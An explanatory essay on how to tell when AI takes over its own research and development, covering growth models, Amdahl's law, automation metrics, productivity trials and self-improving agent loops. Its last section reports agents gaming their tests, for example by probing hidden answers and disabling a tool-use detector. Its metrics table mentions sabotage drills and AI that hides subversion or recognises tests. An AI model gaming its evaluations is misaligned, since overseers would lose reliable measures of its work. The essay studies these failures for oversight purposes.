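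People's effort will probably grow, because a promising AI attracts money and staff, as Bostrom expected. If it grew at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year in the example, the crossover would come after 10 years instead of 6.9, and at 20 percent or more it would never come. Actual growth has been much faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a rate of 0.86 for research labour at the leading companies, so it more than doubles every year. If people's effort kept growing at that rate, the AI could overtake them only if *a* were above 0.43, more than four times its value in the example. But no company can double its staff every year for long, and the AI's share would rise faster once hiring slowed.

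Recalcitrance could rise or fall. Benthall considers the case where it rises with intelligence, for example because the AI makes the easiest discoveries first. If R in the example is 1 + 0.1I instead of 1, the growth in effort and the growth in difficulty cancel out, and capability rises by one unit a year forever. The AI still overtakes the people after 10 years, and by year 30 it supplies 75 percent of the effort. Development can thus become AI-dominated without accelerating. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/(1 + 0.1I), the AI overtakes the people after 5 years, when progress is four times as fast as at the start.

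The transition is sudden if the AI must reach a minimum capability before it can help. Suppose that minimum is 20, and people working alone need 20 years to reach it. The AI then starts to contribute 2 units of effort to their 1, so its share of the effort jumps from zero to 67 percent and the rate of progress triples. If gains take effect only when a company finishes training a new model, the share rises in smaller steps.

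### When people remain the slowest part

The equation also lets any amount of AI effort replace the same amount of human effort, whatever remains to be done. Actual research consists of many different tasks, and an AI that is excellent at some of them may be unable to do others. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the consequence for computers with many processors in 1967. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

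Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project would take people 100 days of sequential work, and an AI works ten times as fast. If the AI can do 80 days' worth, it finishes that part in 8 days. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6 times. If the AI can do 95 days' worth, the project takes 9.5 days of AI work and 5 days of human work, a speed-up of 6.9 times. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the speed-up above 5 times in the first case or 20 times in the second.

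When the AI does 80 percent of the work (f = 0.8), people still account for 20 of the 28 days. Doubling the AI's speed would save only 4 days, while teaching it to do half of what people still do would save 9. With f = 0.95, the AI's part takes longer than the people's, and doubling its speed helps more than giving it new tasks. The two parts take equally long when f = s/(1 + s), where s is how many times as fast as people the AI works. A faster AI therefore has to take over more of the work before people stop being the limiting factor, 91 percent if it works ten times as fast as they do and 99 percent if it works a hundred times as fast.

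*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents. The agents correspond to processors, and the new judgements that only a person can make correspond to the work that extra processors can't speed up. The paper also mentions John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people with more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. An AI company could likewise have its agents run many more routine experiments for every decision its researchers make. This would further raise the AI's share of the total volume of work without changing the pace of new decisions.

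Nobody knows how much of AI research has to be done by people. *AI's most important number has never been measured* makes this point about knowledge work in general. The published estimates come from studies of how people spend their time now, and none measures the minimum human time the work requires. For instance, researchers may spend a tenth of their time reviewing code because the AI can't be trusted to do it, or only because nobody has built a good automatic check yet.

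AI might also be so good at one task that it makes up for slowness elsewhere. In the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant accepts that choosing experiments very well could partly compensate for slow coding and slow runs, but compares research to a chain, which can't be as strong as its strongest link.

Tadepalli's model allows for some compensation of this kind. It divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and a company can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. If AI labour were unlimited, the highest possible increase in research output would be

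(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible and the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law, which is 5 for f = 0.8. With Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61, the ceiling is about 62. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83 plausible, so how far people hold back an AI that does 80 percent of the tasks remains very uncertain.

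AI labour is limited, however. If a company has AI labour equal to nine times that of its human staff, Tadepalli's full formula gives 4.2 times the staff's output when the AI can do half of the tasks, 9.2 times at 80 percent, and 10 times at 90 percent. Beyond that, teaching the AI more tasks adds nothing, because the company can already spread all its human and AI labour evenly over the work. The two kinds of labour then add together, as in the equation with H and aI.

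Credit for this progress can shift to the AI at a very different time from when the progress happens. When the AI in this example can do 99 percent of the tasks, it still achieves nothing alone, because every task is necessary to some degree, so its Shapley share is only 45 percent. Once it learns the last 1 percent, it could achieve nine times as much alone as the staff could, and its Shapley share jumps to 90 percent, although research goes no faster than before. In practice, an AI would probably do the last tasks badly before it did them well, so its share would rise more gradually.

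### Cost, copies, speed and ideas

An AI can contribute more if it becomes cheaper to run, if more copies work at once, if each copy works faster, or if its ideas get better. These changes often happen together, but they would shift the balance in different ways.

The balance shifts gradually as AI models need less computing power to do the same work. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If the computing power needed to run the models that do research fell at the same rate, the same chips could run about three times as many copies every year. The AI would then do more work on tasks it can already do, but it wouldn't become able to do new ones.

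The number of copies can also rise suddenly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI matched expert researchers at running costs similar to today's, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Hiring people takes time, but a company could start most of these copies as soon as it had a good enough model. This resembles the example in which the AI contributes nothing until its capability reaches 20, except that the jump could be much larger.

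More copies are not always useful, though. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* considers a company with more ideas than computing power to test them. It would not be worth running even one copy of an AI researcher whose ideas were no better than the best human researcher's, because each copy would use computing power and add ideas to a queue that was already too long.

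An AI's speed matters most for steps that must be done in sequence, because extra copies don't help there. But the AI's thinking is only part of the sequence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. These waits limit progress without increasing people's share of the credit for it.

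Testing can be slow even for small programs. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) report a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 percent improvement takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, or about a day on a home computer. They expect testing to take a larger share of the time as an AI becomes more complex, because it can fail in more ways. Higher speed would therefore probably shift the balance gradually, and by less than the increase in speed.

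A small improvement in the AI's ideas can change who leads the research while barely changing its pace. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and has many more proposals than it can test. Of its researchers' proposals, 10 percent succeed. If the AI's success rate is 9 percent and the company knows both rates, it would test only human proposals and get 10 successes a month. If a new model raises the AI's rate to 11 percent, the company would test only AI proposals and get 11. The AI's share of the tested ideas would go from zero to 100 percent, while progress would rise by a tenth. Real companies don't know success rates this precisely, and people and AI are good at different kinds of ideas, so the change would probably take longer, but the AI's share could still rise much faster than the quality of its ideas.

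Bostrom thought that a single missing insight might hold AI back until everything else was ready. Once somebody found it, improving the AI further would take very little effort, and the balance could shift almost at once. A commenter on the reading-group guide replied that this seldom happens on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a more gradual path. They divide self-improvement into about 30 sublevels, including faster chips, more hardware, learning, better code and a larger number of AIs. They expect diminishing returns at each sublevel, but the gains could multiply. Improving each of 30 sublevels by 10 percent would make the whole system about 17 times as good, without a breakthrough on any of them.

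## What evidence would show where a system stands?

A company's models have passed the crossover if, given the same outside help, they would make more progress without the staff than the staff would without them. Nobody can observe these two amounts of progress directly, because people and AI work on the same models at the same time. But a company can measure code and spending, for example, and run experiments that temporarily separate the two contributions.

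### Fourteen metrics that companies could collect

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research and how that automation affects progress and human oversight. They think no single metric is reliable, but several together can make up for each other's weaknesses.

| Metric | What it measures | How it can mislead |
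|---|---|---|
| 1. Research benchmarks | AI's scores on tasks such as coding, replicating papers and choosing ideas to test | Real research has vaguer goals, and test answers can leak into training data |
| 2. Comparison of people, AI and mixed teams | How well each does on the same tasks | The result depends on the tasks and on how expert the people are |
| 3. Sabotage drills | How often a company's checks catch an AI that has orders to sabotage research | An AI might behave differently without such orders |
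| 4. Misalignment tests | AI's tendency to scheme, sabotage or cheat | The AI may recognise that it is in a test |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | The figure does not reveal the cause of the gain |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much people use AI and how much they think it helps | People misjudge the benefit and stop counting work that AI has taken over |
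| 7. AI's part in major decisions | How AI contributes to decisions about training runs, computing budgets and releases | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research itself and on directing or checking AI | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| 9. Defects in AI's work | Share of AI outputs with errors, and when somebody found them | Checks designed for human errors may miss those of AI |
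| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | The AI may hide them |
| 11. Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and output of researchers | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| 12. Use of computing power | Amounts that go to training, experiments, research agents and customers | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Larger training runs or dearer chips also raise it |
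| 14. Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Companies could report some of these metrics immediately, because they already run benchmarks and misalignment tests, and their accounts contain the capital share. Defects are harder to track, because the company has to record which parts of each output came from AI. Publishing two of the metrics, the use of computing power and AI's part in major decisions, would reveal a company's strategy to its rivals. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide averages. A company might also understate its automation for fear of regulation, which is a reason for outsiders to check the figures.

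Metrics 3, 4, 9 and 10 mainly concern oversight, but the record of defects also helps to show how much people and AI each contribute to progress. If people regularly catch errors that no AI check would have caught, they contribute even if they produce nothing themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, published *Technical primer* on November 30, 2026, a guide that covers what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. According to *Technical primer*, AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If that is right, more evidence about coding would add little, and the most useful evidence would show whether AI has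 begun to take over setting priorities and judging results.

### Expected readings at the six stages

The table lists seven kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, and what each should look like at Yudkowsky's six stages. The entries follow from the definitions of the stages, and nobody has checked them against a real project.

| Evidence | Compiler-like help | Occasional secondary help | Strongly programmer-dominated | Weakly programmer-dominated | Rough equality | AI in the lead |
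|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output volume | All machine code, no source code | Small | Anything up to nearly all | Usually most | Usually most | Usually nearly all |
| Task success and human intervention | Fixed routines only | Success on a few components | Success on many defined tasks, with people directing | Success on most tasks, but people do better | AI matches people overall | AI does better, and people's corrections rarely help |
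| AI's share of the ideas in the final model, weighted by gain | None | Almost none | A few minor ideas | A large minority | About half | Most |
| AI's share of research labour costs | Near zero | Near zero | Usually small | Depends on prices | Depends on prices | Depends on prices, often large |
| Controlled trials | AI alone achieves nothing | AI alone achieves almost nothing | AI alone achieves very little | AI alone achieves less than people alone | AI alone achieves about as much | AI alone achieves more |
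| Rate of progress, if people's effort is constant and research gets no harder | One-off gain | Unchanged | Slightly faster | Less than doubled | Doubled | More than doubled |
| Whether a new AI makes better improvements than the last | No | Only after people upgrade it | Only after people upgrade it | Yes, mainly because of people's changes | Yes, because of both sides' changes | Yes, mainly because of AI's changes |

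### Code, tokens and completed tasks

Code volume is the easiest evidence to collect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has discussed how much research progress this figure represents. By Amdahl's law, if half of the time goes to other work that every piece of code requires, instant coding could at most double output.

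An eightfold rise could not happen under such a strict limit. Engineers may now write code that was not worth their time before, such as tests of unpromising ideas, or they may use code that is now easy to produce to avoid other work. Either way, research has probably sped up by much less than eight times. Kwa gives this kind of analysis as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

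Other measures of volume have similar problems. An agent that needs three attempts at a task uses about three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as one that succeeds on the first try, so a worse agent can appear to do more work. Low volume doesn't prove that AI contributes little either, since stating a good idea takes very few words.

Task success is better evidence because it excludes useless output. But a benchmark contains only tasks that somebody has already defined and knows how to score, and defining the task is often a large part of research. Most of the benchmarks that Chan and colleagues found cover software engineering, and few cover choosing ideas.

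How often people have to step in is some evidence about this missing part, but some interventions matter more than others. If an agent runs 200 experiments, a researcher might step in twice, once to restart a crashed machine and once to point out that the whole series rests on a faulty test. The agent worked alone 99 percent of the time, yet all its results would have been worthless without the second intervention. Interventions can also become rarer because people have stopped checking. If employees approve whatever an agent proposes, no person is really making the decision, even though the company's permission rules still say that one does.

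### Where the ideas came from

To find out who had the ideas, a company could list every change that went into a new model and trace each to whoever first proposed it. It would then have to weight the changes by their effect. For example, AI might have proposed 30 of a new model's 40 changes, while the 10 that people proposed account for 70 percent of the gain. The usual way to measure a change's effect is to train the model again without it. This would be very expensive at full scale, so companies would have to use smaller models, on which some changes have a different effect.

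Ideas also pass back and forth between people and AI. If a researcher asks an agent to try changing the order of the training data, and the agent finds an order that works, each contributed part of the idea. A researcher can also pick the three changes worth testing from a thousand that an agent proposes, much as Lenat sorted EURISKO's rules.

It is therefore better to record who selected each idea as well as who proposed it. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar approach for major decisions, using a survey to record whether AI supplied the options, provided the analysis, drafted the documents, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant modification. People may not make these selections for long. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks,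 in some cases more accurately than human experts.

### Spending on labour and computing

The capital share is simple to calculate, but it combines the computing that runs AI research agents with the very different computing used for training and experiments. Suppose a company spends $200 million a year on researchers, $100 million on running AI agents that do research, and $700 million on training and experiments. Its capital share is 80 percent, yet the agents account for only a third of its spending on human and AI research labour. If it doubles its spending on training and experiments, the capital share rises to 88 percent, although the agents do no more work.

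Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with figures on how the company uses its computing power. If the part used by its research agents grows faster than the part used to serve customers, the company is probably automating its research and not merely growing.

Headcount may not show how close a company is to the crossover, because the company could keep hiring until shortly before it, or even after it. People can become more valuable just before AI replaces them, since each remaining human task delays more AI work.

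In a note, Chan and colleagues mention a broader version of the capital share that would measure how far AI research could continue without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This version would also cover chip designers and factory workers, who Hanson thought were missing from accounts of self-improving AI.

### Trials with AI allowed or forbidden

The best evidence on how much AI helps with a given task comes from randomised trials. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from these projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they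 mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), so AI assistance in this setting had reached at most the stage of occasional secondary help. The setting was unfavourable to AI because the programmers knew their own code very well, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

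METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

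METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

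An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. A developer has six tasks of 10 hours each, on which AI saves 5 percent, and four of 20 hours each, on which it saves 90 percent. All ten would take 140 hours by hand and 65 with AI, a saving of 54 percent. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5 percent. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the actual error was probably smaller, but this kind of error grows as people rely more on AI.

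METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, which people might be more willing to complete. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that participants can't hold any back. It could also randomly assign people, rather than individual tasks, to the AI or no-AI condition. This would solve the problem of participants choosing which tasks to submit, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

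Trials of this kind compare people who have AI with people who do not, so they measure uplift. However well METR designs them, they cannot locate the crossover, because uplift does not show whether people or AI deserve most of the credit. Determining this also requires a third group, in which AI works without people. The second metric of Chan and colleagues compares these three groups, and a company could calculate the Shapley shares from the results.

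### What people believe about AI's help

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but people can badly misjudge their own work, as the 2025 trial showed. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20 percent, although the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with it. Even though they had just done the tasks, they were off by about 40 percentage points and wrong about whether AI had helped at all.

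In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

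A gain in speed can differ from a gain in value because people start doing things that were not worth doing before. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if everything else goes no faster, the week's work would previously have taken 3.9 weeks. But if the website is of little use, the researcher's work is hardly more valuable than before.

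METR doubts that even the answers about value are accurate. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

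If the respondents misjudged their speed as much as the developers in the trial did, a task they thought took half the usual time would really take 90 percent of it, and they would be working about 11 percent faster, not twice as fast. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large. For this reason, METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers as well as the people who use the tools. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

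### The rate of progress

If AI is doing a lot of useful research, progress should speed up, regardless of how much people believe AI is helping. The usual measure of progress is computing efficiency. If reaching a fixed score takes half as much computing power as a year ago, efficiency has doubled. Unlike uplift on single tasks, this measure covers the whole research process, including any delays between steps.

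But the efficiency of a design can depend on its scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, with the older LSTM. In small training runs the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and in runs about thirty times as large it was 26 times as efficient. A company that switched to much larger runs could therefore report a fourfold gain in efficiency without any new ideas. The measure also misses changes in the best score achievable with any amount of computing power.

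METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead used benchmark scores to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

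A doubled rate of progress, even if measured precisely, is compatible with almost any division of credit between AI and other causes. A company that doubled both its staff and its computing power might progress twice as fast without any help from AI. Linch (2026), however, argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling understates AI's contribution, because AI speeds up the research work but does not supply more chips or data, and because research has diminishing returns. For example, if progress grew with the square root of the research work, AI would have to quadruple the work to double progress, and would then supply three quarters of the work, not half.

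A lack of acceleration proves just as little, because the AI's share of the work can grow without speeding up progress if the system is also getting harder to improve. A change in the rate of progress is most informative when a company knows what else changed, such as headcount, computing power and the difficulty of the remaining problems.

### Whether each AI improves AI better than the last

The last kind of evidence is a direct test of recursion. A company gives two generations of its AI the same small model, computing budget and goal, and compares how much each improves the model. If the newer generation improves it more, the company's AI has become better at improving AI.

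To find out whether its staff or its AI contributed more to a better model, a company would need two branches. Starting from the same model, its staff could build one successor without AI, and the AI could build another without staff. The original and both successors would then each try to improve the same small model. If the original raised the small model's score by 10 points, the staff's successor by 13 and the AI's successor by 15, the AI would have contributed more than the staff to the ability to make further improvements. This would be evidence about both recursion and domination, which the other tests examine separately.

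The result could still mislead if the newer model saw the solution in its training data, or if the score is so close to its maximum that there is little left to gain. A larger model may do better only because more is spent on running it, so the budget should include that cost. Improvement in one round is also weak evidence of how much the next will bring. If successive generations scored 10, 15, 16 and 16.2 points, each would be better than the one before, but progress would have nearly stopped by the last.

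### A combined test for the crossover

A fair test must cover a fixed period, such as the time between two generations of models, and give people and AI equal access to chips and published research. Two findings together would then justify claiming that a company's line of models had passed the crossover.

First, AI working alone would have to make more progress than the staff working alone. That work would have to include choosing goals and deciding which results to trust, because a trial limited to coding would leave out what people still do best. Second, changes that AI both proposed and selected would have to account for more than half of the improvement in the model the company actually built. This second condition excludes an AI that could lead the research but is not allowed to.

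The claim would also be stronger if the AI's successor were better at improving AI than the staff's successor. Otherwise the AI might be using up improvements that the staff's last upgrade had made possible, and people could regain the lead when these ran out. The crossover could still have happened without this third finding.

Evidence that AI alone did worse than people alone, for instance because it kept building on false results that nobody corrected, would count against the claim that development is AI-dominated. The claim would also fail if most of the gain came from ideas that people had proposed or selected. If AI proposed and selected most of the improvements but could not work alone, one could say that it did most of the work, but not that it would make more progress than the staff if each had to continue without the other.

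A company is unlikely to stop normal work for several months to run this test. It could run a small version, with three groups that each have a few percent of its computing power, although results from small models do not always hold for large ones. It could also estimate removal losses from ordinary interruptions. Suppose a normal week brings 4 units of progress, a week when the AI is unavailable brings 1.5, and a holiday week when the staff are away brings 2.5. The AI then appears to be ahead, because its absence loses 2.5 units and the staff's absence loses 1.5. But one week is too short to be conclusive, because agents can spend a holiday carrying out plans that people made before they left, and people who rarely program by hand need time to get used to it again.

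Even a reliable test would not satisfy everyone who wants to know where AI research is heading. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, held a workshop where experts disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that new data might not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. The combined test avoids much of this dispute because it concerns only who contributed more over a period that has already ended.

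That also limits its use as a warning. Chan and colleagues note that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened, and that a single task only people can do may hold back research that is otherwise automated. When AI learns that task, most of the metrics will barely change, although the AI's Shapley share may rise sharply. A company that failed the test with one generation of models could pass it easily with the next, so it would have to repeat the test for every generation.

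## Has AI already taken over improvement in small, bounded systems?

AI has already taken over improvement in some bounded loops. AI agents have spent days improving a program or a training method without help, and in two cases from 2026 the result beat what skilled people had produced. But people still chose the goal, the test and the budget, and each loop covered only a small part of AI development.

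One part of the work can become AI-dominated long before the whole does. Suppose writing agents' code accounts for a fifth of a system's improvement. If AI supplies 90 percent of that fifth and 10 percent of the rest, its share of the total is 26 percent.

### A loop that people have to set up

Most of these systems repeat the same few steps. An AI proposes a change to a program, a computer runs the new version, and a test scores it. The system keeps the change if the score is good enough and otherwise discards it. The next proposal builds on whatever the system has kept.

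Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is a well-known example. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, the code that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve then draws earlier programs from a database and asks language models to modify them. It compiles and scores the results, and adds only the top-ranked correct ones to the database. The ranking also favours some variety, for example in program length, so that the search explores more than one idea.

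*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's applications. Better solutions to any of these can make AI cheaper to train or run. But finding them doesn't make AlphaEvolve a better improver, so in Liu and colleagues' formula, *X* improves while *I* stays the same.

Setting up the loop can take longer than running it. AlphaEvolve wrote the programs, but people did much of the work of defining what counted as a good one. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

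### Agents that rewrite agents

Two other systems apply the loop to an AI agent's harness, the code around the language model that controls what it reads, which tools it can use and how it checks its work. They do not change the model's weights.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit whole files. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. OpenAI's o1 model read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement. The parent then made this change to its own code, and the resulting agent joined the archive if it could still edit code.

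A run took about two weeks. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent. That was comparable to the score of the best open-source agent whose result the benchmark's team had confirmed, but below those of the best closed-source agents. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other things, the agents learned to replace a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and the models. They also wrote the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not change those rules.

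The other system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI. The newsletter The Innermost Loop reported in *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) that AIDE² had beaten two years of hand-tuning in eight unattended days. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works. In an inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, with a fixed amount of money to spend on each. In an outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The research agent sees one score as it works, but the outer loop uses results on hidden data to decide whether to keep each rewrite.

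In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Engineers' agent |
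|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest problems) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent is far ahead of the engineers' agent on ALE-Bench and probably ahead on weather forecasting, where the engineers' agent had widely varying results over only three runs. On the other two benchmarks, its lead is about the size of the measurement error or smaller.

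However, the engineers had spent two years building the agent that did all the rewriting, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7. They had also chosen the tasks and budgets and written the rule for which rewrites to keep. As with EURISKO, the division of credit depends on the period counted. AI did everything during the eight days, but people deserve a large share of the credit if the period includes building the loop.

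### An open research problem in five days

In April 2026, Anthropic gave AI agents a research problem instead of a piece of code to improve. The problem, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to label its training data. This resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves.

A method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model trained this way would be right 80 percent of the time, a method that gets the strong model to 70 percent closes half of the gap and scores 0.5.

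Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working in separate environments but sharing code and findings. They worked for 800 hours in total, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They had the researchers' code to start from, and if the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The researchers were also adapting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result is still strong evidence that a team of agents can outdo a small human effort on a problem with a clear score, but it is weaker evidence that one agent is a better researcher than one person.

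People chose the problem, the two small models, the data and the scoring measure. They gave each agent a different, loosely described research direction. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few kinds of idea and made slower progress. But in preliminary trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they organised the work themselves.

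The agents made most of the progress on the small problem, but their ideas did not transfer reliably. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspected they had drawn out the model's own judgements poorly, since they had tried only one simple way of doing so.

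They think the main human task in such research will now be to design measures that agents can score better on without exploiting them. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for deception and other alignment failures. This also depends on people having found a way to score the problem.

### Gamed tests and lucky scores

A loop keeps whatever scores well, so any flaw in the test can end up in the result. The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found that every type of loop it covered depends on how reliable its improvement signal is.

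Anthropic's agents exploited their tests in four ways, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted. On the mathematics data, agents labeled the most common answer to a problem as correct, which it often was, without using either model. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Finally, they recovered some of the hidden answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose.

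The agents could make unlimited submissions. A cap on submissions suppressed these tricks only when it was very strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours. The score of 0.97 comes from chat-preference data, which Wen and colleagues used because it was harder to game. But the agents had used the test scores to choose their methods, so even this figure may be somewhat too high.

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal was to stop an agent from making up the output of tools it had not run. The scoring code looked for markers that the agent's software added whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the detector and left the problem unsolved. A legitimate solution scored 1.67 out of 2. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the scoring code.

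In AIDE², by contrast, gaming declined. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on code for graphics processors, where a program can be fast in an isolated test but slow or broken in a real training run. They counted a result as gaming if the program crashed in the training run or lost more than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the engineers' agent. (In July, The Innermost Loop had reported a fall from 63 to 34 percent.) Nobody knows which rewrites caused the improvement. The hidden scores probably helped, because about a quarter of the working rewrites that the loop rejected had raised the visible score but not the hidden one. The loop also repaired a faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it.

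Other loops have done worse. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems. In one study, a robot passed its test if it reached any point within a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. New skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the actual task in 123 rounds. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every skill the system accepted. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports similar trouble with changes that pass benchmarks but fail in use, and considers this the central engineering problem of self-improvement.

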